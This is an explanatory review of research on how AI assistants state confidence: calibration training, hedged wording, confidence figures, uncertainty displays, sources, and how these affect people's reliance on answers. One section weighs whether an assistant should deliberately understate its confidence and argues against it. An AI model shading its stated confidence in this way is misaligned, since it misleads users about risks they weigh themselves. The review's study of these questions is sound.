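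### Can training improve stated confidence?

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to state confidence that better matched how often it was right. They collected several answers from the model to each training question and measured how often the answers agreed. They then checked how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that percentage as its confidence. For example, if answers given nine times out of ten were right only 60% of the time, the model learned to state about 60%.

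Before the training, the model gave nearly every answer a confidence of 85%, 90% or 95%. The table shows the results of training it on three subjects together and testing it on those subjects and three new ones.

| Test questions | Calibration error before | After | Discrimination before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (trained) | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Academic subjects (trained) | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
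| Trivia (trained) | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law (new) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Calibration improved greatly on new questions from the trained subjects, partly because it was very poor to begin with. An overconfident model with a calibration error of 0.75 can be getting at most a quarter of the questions right. That is very low for school maths and suggests that the model had little room to work through the problems.

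In the new subjects, calibration error fell by only 0.03 on average, and on common misconceptions it nearly doubled. This may be because the model had learned a level of doubt that suited the training questions but was too cautious elsewhere. Discrimination improved in all three subjects, by about 0.05 on average. So the training taught the model something general about which answers to doubt, but much less about how much confidence to state.

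The team also trained the model to say which of two questions it was more likely to get right. This training alone did not improve the confidence numbers it gave for single answers. Training on both tasks together worked better than training on single answers alone, lowering calibration error in the new subjects to between 0.13 and 0.15. For common misconceptions, however, the error was still higher than before any training.

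*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes similar training for hedges. It uses a score on which 1 means the strength of the hedge always matches how consistently the model gives the answer, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, scored 0.52 with an ordinary prompt and 0.58 when the prompt asked for hedges. After training on one set of questions, it scored 0.78 on that set and 0.76 and 0.77 on two others. The share of right answers fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

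These gains carried over much better than the gains in calibration, but the target was easier. The score compares the hedge with the model's consistency, regardless of whether the answer is right. A model that gives the same outdated opening hours every time would get full marks for calling them certain. Matching consistency can also produce odd replies. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the trained model answered that "it is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". That may accurately describe its guesses, but "I don't know" would have been more useful to the user.

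In the experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, the choice of training target strongly affected calibration. When the team trained the model to state its raw consistency, without looking up how often such answers were right, discrimination was about the same, but calibration error was between 0.23 and 0.40 in the trained subjects. Weather services can compare their forecasts with the outcome every day, but a developer has to use marked questions to make that comparison, and the results suggest doing so separately for each subject that matters.

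### Should an assistant understate its confidence?

A missed danger usually does more harm than a needless check, so it might seem wise for an assistant to sound a little less sure than it is. Weather forecasting has a well-known bias of this kind.

In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim compared the American broadcaster's forecasts from November 2004 to January 2006 with the weather at 42 places. Forecasts between 40% and 90% for the next day or so were reliable, but low ones were not. The channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions.

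Bickel and Kim suggest that this came from the channel's software rather than a deliberate choice by the forecasters. Forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program adjusted the percentage to fit. The program classed all chances below 30% as dry weather, so it seems to have treated them as much the same. In a later table, *TWC Southeast*, rain followed about 17% of the channel's 20% forecasts. That table covers six south-eastern states from 2008 to 2010 and includes forecasts made up to nine days ahead, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one.

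Whatever its cause, such a bias can lead people to make worse decisions. A house painter who will work at a 10% chance of rain but not at 20% would postpone a job every time the channel gave a same-day forecast of 20%, even though about 17 of every 18 postponed jobs could have gone ahead in dry weather.

The cost-loss rule shows how shading would affect whether the traveller checks each of the two answers. The assistant is 85% sure of each answer, so the true chance of error is 15%, but it could shade this by saying "70% sure". Checking the tram takes five minutes, and a wrong tram wastes 20. Checking the visa takes effort worth $10, and a mistake costs $800. One traveller follows the cost-loss rule, while another checks any answer with a stated chance of error above 20%, whatever is at stake.

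| Traveller | Assistant says | Tram: average cost | Visa: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | "85% sure" | 3 minutes (no check) | $10 (checks) |
| Follows the rule | "70% sure" | 5 minutes (checks) | $10 (checks) |
| Checks above 20% | "85% sure" | 3 minutes (no check) | $120 (no check) |
| Checks above 20% | "70% sure" | 5 minutes (checks) | $10 (checks) |

Shading the probability can't help the traveller who follows the rule. The true probability already leads to the best choice, so a false one either changes nothing or leads to a worse choice. For the other traveller, shading saves $110 on the visa and wastes two minutes on the tram, which seems well worth it. The road-salting students took too few precautions when the risk was just high enough to justify them, which suggests that many people are like this second traveller.

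That is the best argument for shading, and it depends on the stakes of the visa question. If the assistant can tell that a mistake would be serious, it can say so: "I'm 85% sure, but check the embassy's website, because a mistake could make you miss your flight." This gives the second traveller the same reason to check without misleading the first. If the assistant can't tell what the stakes are, it would have to shade every answer, including those about trams.

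Shading probabilities also stops working once people notice it. Bickel and Kim advised readers to adjust The Weather Channel's forecasts of 30% or less before using them. Regular viewers who did so would cancel out the bias, but newcomers would still be misled. If an assistant always said "70%" when it meant 85%, its most attentive users would learn to add 15 points, and it would then have to shade further to influence them.

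ffrench-Constant and colleagues call underconfidence preferable to overconfidence in most uses, and the visa question supports them. Told "100% sure", even the traveller who follows the rule would skip the check, at an average cost of $120. But this is a reason to prefer one error to another, not to introduce an error on purpose. Nor does doubt about the assistant's own record call for shading. If its "85%" answers might be wrong 5% of the time or 25% of the time, and both are equally plausible, the right figure for a single decision is the average, 15%.

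If a model's "85%" answers are right 60% of the time, the assistant should say 60% instead. This is calibration, which is different from shading a number down out of caution. For most overconfident models, calibration would help far more than shading could. It also has a clear stopping point, because someone can check the new figure against the record.

Shading estimates also conflicts with the OpenAI Model Spec's aim of letting users make their own decisions, because a user can't weigh a risk correctly if the assistant has doubled its estimate of that risk without saying so.

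## Does stated uncertainty lead people to rely on AI answers more wisely?

A well-calibrated "60% sure" is useful only if people act on it. Experiments show fairly consistently that people accept fewer of an assistant's answers when it hedges. But relying on the assistant more wisely means rejecting its wrong answers while still accepting its right ones, and few experiments have measured both.

### How to score reliance

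An answer is either right or wrong, and its reader either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible results:

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Good decision | Underreliance |
| Answer is wrong | Overreliance | Good decision |

Suppose an assistant answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Whenever its user rejects an answer, they work out their own, which is right 70% of the time whether or not the assistant was right.

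Without hedges, the user accepts all 100 answers. If the assistant puts "I'm not sure, but" in front of every answer, the user grows wary and accepts only 60, but can't tell which 60 to choose. If it hedges just 40 answers, 24 of which are wrong, the user rejects those 40 and accepts the rest.

| Hedges | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | User's final answers right |
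|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| On every answer | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 | 70 |
| On 40 answers, mostly wrong ones | 54 | 16 | 6 | 24 | 82 |

Hedging everything cuts overreliance from 30 answers to 18, but it also leads the user to reject 28 right answers. The user does extra work on 40 questions and ends up with the same number right as without hedges. Well-placed hedges lead to as many rejections but 12 more correct answers. A researcher who measured only how often people accepted the answers would see no difference between the two kinds of hedging.

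The result for blanket hedging depends on how good the user's own answers are. Suppose that the assistant is right with probability *p*, the user working alone is right with probability *u*, and the hedges make the user reject a share *r* of the answers at random. The share of final answers that are right is then

$$(1-r)\,p + r\,u = p + r\,(u-p)$$

Blanket hedging helps if the user does better alone than the assistant does. Otherwise it is useless or harmful. With *r* at 40%, a user who would be right 95% of the time by looking everything up would go from 70 right answers to 80. A user who would be right only half the time alone would drop from 70 to 62. Researchers who test hedges choose how often the assistant is wrong, and that choice can determine whether the hedges seem to work.

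### Random hedges on medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 Americans eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them use any source they liked. One group of 114 worked without AI. The others saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search assistant. The team had adapted these answers from replies Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

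One group of 104 people saw answers without hedges. A second group of 92 saw half the answers open with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". A third group of 94 saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", on half the answers. The software placed the hedges at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong.

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
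|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75%* | 78% |
| Answered correctly | 74% | 64% | 73%* | 68% |
| Reported searching the internet | 93% | 19% | 27% | 23% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 |
| Minutes per question | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Asterisks mark the hedged groups that differed significantly from the group without hedges. First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9. Ratings of the assistant's trustworthiness barely changed (3.90 without hedges and 3.86 with first-person hedges), which again shows that such ratings are a poor guide to what people do.

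Agreement is only a rough measure of reliance, because people who never saw the assistant's answers still gave the same ones 58% of the time. But since exactly half the answers were right, we can use the first two rows of the table to estimate how often people agreed with right and wrong answers separately. Agreement with wrong answers was about 67% without hedges and about 52% with first-person hedges, while agreement with right answers stayed at 95% or more. These shares are approximate because the averages come from separate statistical models. Kim and colleagues also attribute the gain in accuracy to less overreliance, though much overreliance remained.

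Hedges were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones, so the most likely explanation for why they helped is that they led people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A search usually confirms a right answer and overturns a wrong one, so even a badly placed hedge can help if checking is easy. The user in the imaginary example couldn't benefit in this way because they had nothing to check the answer against.

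The benefit also extended to answers without a hedge. People in the first-person group got 76% right when they saw a hedge and 74% when they didn't, which is not a significant difference. Frequent hedging may have made them warier of everything the assistant said, which was sensible given that half its answers were wrong. But they were still only about as accurate as people who had no assistant, and those people worked faster.

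There is only limited evidence that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. Only first-person hedges made a significant difference compared with no hedges, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. A hedge also lowered agreement more within the impersonal group (from 85% to 71%) than within the first-person group (from 80% to 73%). The clearest difference was that people were less keen to use the assistant that said "I'm not sure". A developer who cares about repeat use might prefer impersonal wording for that reason alone.

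### How strong should the wording be?

"I'm not sure, but" is one of many hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on trivia answers that opened with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
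| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People clearly respond to the strength of a phrase. The drop is much steeper than in the medical experiment, where people still agreed with over 70% of hedged answers, though some of them had looked the answer up and found that the assistant was right. The gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" is surprisingly wide, since most writers would treat them as the same, but it may partly be chance. Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses to each phrase.

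The effect of a phrase also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

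People who read Japanese relied more on answers in Japanese than in English, whichever marker of certainty or doubt the answers contained. The same person could therefore treat a hedge as a warning in one language and overlook it in the other. Rathi and colleagues link this to how often Japanese speakers hedge, which makes each hedge less informative. OpenAI's GPT-4o also hedged often in Japanese, wording 59% of its answers tentatively, but the extra hedging did not make people correspondingly more careful.

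The team estimated the danger in each language by multiplying how often people relied on strongly worded answers by how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong.

| Language | Relied on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

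Rathi and colleagues call the last column "overreliance risk", but nobody in the experiment relied on a wrong answer, because people saw only how the answers began. The two figures behind it come from different questions, and multiplying them works only if people are as likely to rely on a strongly worded error as on a strongly worded truth. The product is also the risk per strongly worded answer, and such answers may be rarer in Japanese. The finding about how people read hedges is therefore better supported than the ranking of languages.

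In an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee, *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025), 156 people played Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help from a simulated assistant that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the advice was accurate.

If hedges worked only by informing people, an assistant should do best when the confidence it expresses matches its accuracy. One possible reason for the result is that mild doubt keeps players thinking without putting them off the advice. But the evidence comes from a word game with simulated help, which is too narrow to support a general rule.

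### Do people notice when the confidence is wrong?

Another problem is that people may take percentages at face value. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with photos of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants guessed which city a photo showed, saw a scripted AI's suggestion with a confidence figure, and then gave a final answer. People working alone got about 65% of such photos right. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in a third.

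In the first experiment, 126 people did ten practice photos without learning the right answers, said whether they thought the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high, and then did 30 more photos. During practice in the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and showed them the result after each photo.

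| Average stated confidence | Told about calibration? | Recognised the mismatch | Misuse rate (following wrong advice) | Disuse rate (rejecting right advice) | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 12 of 42 | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | – | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 11 of 42 | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 32 of 42 | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
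| 70% | Yes | – | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 31 of 42 | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

(The misuse and disuse rates are good for comparing groups but can't be simple shares of all the wrong and right advice. People who followed 28% of wrong advice and rejected 73% of right advice would have adopted little more than a quarter of it, and that group adopted 57%.)

With calibrated confidence, people and AI together did better than either alone, at roughly 77%. An error of ten points in either direction wiped out about 40% of the gain. Overconfidence led people to follow more wrong advice, and underconfidence led them to reject more right advice. The two errors cost about the same here, which counts against having an assistant understate its confidence to be on the safe side. (A wrong city costs no more than a missed right one, though, and that isn't true of visas.)

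Most people in the first experiment didn't spot the mismatch, which is hardly surprising because they never learned which answers were right. Even with the results, they could have learned little from ten photos, because an AI that is right 80% of the time gets seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

Telling people that the AI was miscalibrated didn't lead them to rely on it appropriately. People with the calibrated version adopted 59% of its advice. Those told that their AI was overconfident adopted only 46%, compared with 70% in the first experiment, even though the AI was as accurate as before. This group had overcorrected, following fewer wrong suggestions but rejecting more right ones, so their gain in accuracy barely changed. Those told that their AI was underconfident should have relied on it more, but the increase was small and not significant.

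Li and colleagues suggest that distrust of the AI's confidence figures led people to distrust its answers too. The explanation given to participants may have made this worse. It illustrated overconfidence with an AI that stated 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap. A plainer message, such as "when the AI states 80% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time", might have worked better because people could have applied it directly. Correcting the figure before anyone sees it would be better still.

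Every group saw a confidence figure, so neither experiment shows whether displaying an accurate one is better than displaying none. But the harm from a ten-point error is a good reason for developers to test the figure's accuracy before adding it to a product.

### Wrong answers with no sign of doubt

Most AI answers don't express uncertainty, either in words or as a number. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) examined how such answers affect readers' own sense of uncertainty. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time.

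In the first two experiments, which had 624 participants in total, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, while people with AI available declined 6% and 3% of the time. The other three experiments also scored the answers. In each of these, half the participants could win 10 cents for a right answer and lose 10 cents for a wrong one.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
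|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 812 people, advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 843 people, advice on request, reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 853 people, advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right than people without it, so some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. They were also much more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it when no money was at stake. Putting money at stake made people consult the AI a little less and improved their accuracy, but closed only a small part of the gap. Under the payment rule in the table's second experiment, the average person with AI would have lost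 about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it.

It is reasonable to use an AI model's answer if you expect the model to be right most of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, and people with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 74 out of 100. Their choice to answer was consistent with that confidence. They were too confident, but the assistant had given them nothing that would have made them less so.

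An honest hedge such as "I'm guessing" might have changed this, but the experiments didn't test any. They also used questions the team had picked to make the model fail. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got most of the same questions right, though all three failed on the hardest, so a stronger model would have misled people less often. People's unwillingness to say "I don't know" would do much less harm if the advice were usually right, but nobody has yet tested whether they would be as unwilling then.

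The paper also describes 2026 experiments in which Shaw and Nave secretly varied the accuracy of an AI model's answers. People who consulted the model when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

AI advice can lower people's confidence as well as raise it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports on an experiment with 440 people in which AI advice that disagreed with their own judgement lowered their confidence, most of all among those who rejected it. The effect may depend on whether people already have a view when they see the advice, because a different answer conflicts with an existing view but gives someone without one an answer they lacked.

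This would also help explain why people sometimes rely on advice too little. According to the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, decision-makers consistently give their own judgement too much weight, even when they know the adviser is better. A hedge may therefore be a useful reminder that the question is still open for readers with no view of their own, but give those who already disagree another excuse to ignore good advice. None of these experiments compared the two groups directly.

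### What people do once they have doubts

Doubt improves a decision only if it leads to a useful action, such as a good check. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) watched 77 people use an assistant based on GPT-4 for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. The team had planted plausible errors in the assistant's replies and measured overreliance by how much those errors affected the finished work.

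People who overrelied on the assistant often skipped the task instructions and pasted in whole blocks of text. Some doubted a false statement, but they asked the assistant a follow-up question about it and accepted the answer. Those who relied on the assistant least read the task carefully at the start and edited what they pasted. The study did not test hedges, but it shows how a hedge could make someone doubtful and still fail to prevent the mistake.

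In real conversations, hedges seem to have only a weak effect on how often users check an answer within the chat. In the chat records that Biswas and Lin analysed, hedged answers were followed by slightly more requests for evidence or confirmation. If 20 users asked "Are you sure?" for every 100 who carried on after an unhedged answer, about 22 would ask for every 100 who carried on after a hedged one. The link with disagreement was weaker. In conversations about technical problems, hedged answers were followed by more requests for confirmation but fewer objections, perhaps because a user with a broken program wants to find out what is wrong and has no alternative answer to propose.

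These associations may not be effects of the hedges, because models probably hedge more on difficult questions, where people might query the answer anyway. The records also include only follow-up questions to the assistant. Asking the assistant again is often a poor check because it may repeat its error. Someone who instead checked a visa rule on the embassy's website would not appear in the figures.

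### The effect on agreement, accuracy and rejected answers

The best-supported finding is that people accept fewer answers when the wording is hedged. The size of the drop varies with the phrase, the language and the effort it takes to look something up. A drop alone doesn't show that people are relying on answers more wisely, since the blanket hedges in the imaginary example also caused one.

Hedges and confidence figures can also make people's final answers more accurate, but only under certain conditions. First-person hedges raised accuracy by 9 points when people could search the internet and half the AI's answers were wrong. In the city task, calibrated percentages raised it by about 5 points more than miscalibrated ones. But when Steyvers and colleagues simulated well-matched wording on specialised questions, accuracy did not improve, because people had no better answers to replace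 the ones they doubted.

Researchers know least about how often doubt about an AI's answers makes people reject correct ones. There was no sign of this in the medical experiment, probably because people could confirm a correct answer by searching. In the city task, people clearly did reject correct answers, both when the AI understated its confidence and when the researchers warned them that it was overconfident. People seem most likely to do this when they can't check an answer and fall back on their own opinion.

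Nearly all these results come from one-off tasks, and most of the assistants were invented or controlled by the researchers:

| Experiment | What people saw | How often the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Fictional search assistant, random hedges | 50% |
| Li and colleagues | Scripted AI with preset confidence | 30% |
| Rathi and colleagues | Opening words of answers | No answers shown |
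| Marcoccia and colleagues | Real model's answers to questions chosen to mislead it | Almost always |

The chat records are the exception, but they don't show which answers were right. No experiment gave people an ordinary assistant with dependable hedges for long enough to learn what its wording meant, so the experiments can't show how reliance changes with repeated use.

The high error rates matter most when applying these findings to other assistants. In the medical experiment, people without AI got 74% right and the assistant got 50% right, so being wary of it was bound to help. But if the same people used an assistant that was right 95% of the time, and constant hedging led them to replace a random 40% of its answers with their own, their accuracy would fall from 95% to about 87%.

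## Where should uncertainty appear in an answer, and what should come with it?

Constant hedging can make people less accurate because it doesn't help them choose which parts of an answer to doubt. An assistant can express doubt about the whole answer, one claim or step in the reasoning, or a single word. But marking doubt in smaller parts of an answer can also make people accept more errors or check less. It seems to help when the assistant identifies the claim in doubt, gives a reason for the doubt and makes the doubt easy to settle.

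### Whole answers, steps or single words?

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 Americans eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Nearly all participants had a degree, and none worked in medicine. Each question came with an answer that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had written in advance, and half of the answers were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open links in the answer or search Google on the same screen.

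Four groups of 48 people read the same answers. One group saw no uncertainty marks. Another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, drawn as a bar. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The team calls this the relation level because it shows how the arguments relate to the claim. The last group saw words shaded red, with darker shades for words the model was less certain of.

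| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 67% | 83% | 52% | 4.25 | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 66% | 77% | 55% | 4.09* | 62% |
| A score for each step | 67% | 82% | 52% | 3.96* | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73%* | 89% | 57% | 4.16 | 65% |

Asterisks mark significant differences from the group without marks. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

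Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, by about six points both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. People may have agreed more because most words in a shaded text stay pale, and they took the pale words to be reliable. The shading was also based on word probabilities, so a red word may reflect uncertainty about wording rather than about a fact. Some participants found the colours a useful guide to what to check, but others called them "visual noise". The team compared about a dozen measures, so the rise in agreement could be due to chance and needs to be replicated.

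People shown the diagram opened links for 32% of the answers, compared with 56% in the group without marks, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They didn't agree with the AI any more often, so Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that studying the diagram replaced checking elsewhere. This resembles how the interviewee took high confidence as proof that somebody had already checked.

Checking less did little harm here, apparently because the questions were so hard that checking often failed. One participant reported searching carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. Checking less would matter much more for a visa question, which people can settle on the embassy's website.

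The whole-answer score and the diagram both lowered people's confidence in their own answers. That was reasonable, since about a third of those answers were wrong and average confidence was around 4 out of 5. But the extra doubt didn't help people find the errors.

The marks differed not only in level of detail but also in how they estimated and displayed uncertainty, so a plain list of claims with a score beside each might not discourage checking the way the diagram did. The team also chose not to correct the scores for overconfidence, and some participants noticed that the scores didn't match the quality of the answers. The experiment is better evidence that more detailed marks can backfire than that any one level of detail is best.

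### Finding the doubtful claim in a long answer

Longer answers give readers more to check. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 regular users of AI read long AI-written texts and highlighted whatever they doubted, including single dates, whole sentences, entire passages and pairs of conflicting statements. One reader asked how something that people had observed in 1054 could have been "first detected" in 1968. Marking uncertainty at only one level, such as the sentence, would have missed some of these doubts. The readers didn't want to check everything, and several asked to see the most doubtful parts first.

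The team then built U-Lens, a tool that marks doubtful points of any size and lists them in order of priority. Each point has a card that explains what may be wrong and suggests how to check it. Another 18 people, aged 18 to 26, used U-Lens on one text and, on another, a simpler display that labelled the support for every sentence as low, medium or high. They had to imagine they were passing each text to a teammate and could make only five checks.

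| | Label on every sentence | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes* |
| Checks spent on points with no error | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5* |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59* |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94* |

People using U-Lens wasted almost none of their checks and finished sooner. But they still misjudged more than a quarter of the points they checked, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

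Users seem to have found the reason for the doubt valuable. Seventeen of the 18 said the cards helped them identify what was at issue. For one of them, a note that two locations might have been confused was enough to make the claim worth checking. Ten said the tool helped them decide what to ask or look for. Eight complained of too much or repeated information, and one of these cared mostly about why the tool doubted the text. A single sentence of explanation may therefore be enough, provided it gives the real reason, since a language model can also invent a plausible one.

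The marks also drew attention away from the unmarked text. Six users worried about this, and one admitted, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully". That is dangerous if an error is unmarked. The team chose texts with a moderate number of errors, so the study can't show what happens when a text contains only one and the tool fails to mark it. The study also required people to make five checks. U-Lens helped them choose what to check, but it might not lead anyone to check when they don't have to.

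### Warnings that apply to every answer

Chat products commonly display a standing notice that the AI can make mistakes. The notice is true, but it has the same fault as a hedge on every answer. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{warning})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{warning})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{right})}$$

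The left side is the odds that an answer is wrong after the reader sees the warning. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the reader sees it, and the second is how often the warning appears on wrong answers divided by how often it appears on right ones.

The assistant in the earlier example gets 30 of 100 answers wrong. If it puts the warning on all 100, the last fraction is 1 and every answer still has a 30% chance of being wrong. If it puts the warning on 24 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones, the last fraction is about 3.5. An answer with the warning then has a 60% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for an answer without it.

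Newcomers can still learn from a general notice that AI makes mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. But many users already know that AI can be wrong. In the medical experiment, several people said they had seen wrong answers before, and participants who saw no marks opened links for more than half the answers.

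Vague warnings may also reduce trust when specific ones would not. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, tested this with forecasts of sea-level rise. A representative sample of 1,174 American adults read that scientists expected the sea to rise by about 4 feet in the next century. Some also read a worst case, and others read both a best and a worst case, from 1 foot to 7 feet.

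According to Stanford (2019), the share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher when they read a best and a worst case than when they read a single figure. A worst case alone did not have this effect. Half the participants then read that storm surges could make the damage worse "in unpredictable ways". Among those who had read both cases, this reduced the share with high trust to 4.9 points below the share among people who had read only the single figure.

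The range expressed bounded uncertainty, which has limits, while the storm-surge sentence expressed irreducible uncertainty, which nobody could put limits on. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, an account by a member of the team, points out that people already expect the temperature to miss a forecast high of 67°F by a little. A range fits that expectation. The storm-surge sentence was also bad news, though, so its vagueness may not explain the whole drop.

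"AI can make mistakes" is closer to the storm-surge sentence than to the range, because it doesn't limit how large the mistakes are or where they might be. The comparison is only suggestive, because the survey measured trust in climate scientists, not what people did with their forecasts. An assistant can often limit the doubt, for example by saying "It opens at either 9 or 10" instead of "opening hours may vary." If it can't, it can at least confine the doubt to one claim, such as "I don't know whether Monday's strike will affect the trams," so that the rest of the answer is still usable.

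### How people check answers now

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Almost 95% said they checked answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the AI provided and seeing what other people had written online. Asking the AI for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots were among the least common.

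People still want to know when a chatbot is unsure. In the same survey, 79% rated this important for health questions and 59% for everyday ones. If people want this information but rarely ask for it, the assistant has to volunteer it. The survey also suggests pairing the doubt with something that helps with the checks people already make, such as a link to a good source.

### Sources and a button to check

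In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how sources affect people's reliance on AI answers. They gave 308 Americans eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI model that was wrong half the time. Some answers included a paragraph of explanation, some had three links to sources, and some had both. Each question was misleading enough that fewer than half the people in a pilot test answered it correctly.

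| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% |

The last column is the average for right and wrong answers. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. A hedge placed at random can't be relied on to do this.

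Yet people opened a source for only 22% to 28% of the answers that included sources. Some of the effect came from the mere presence of links, since participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible and that their absence was a red flag. When the AI was wrong, sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, but an invented link could add the same credibility without giving anyone a way to discover the error.

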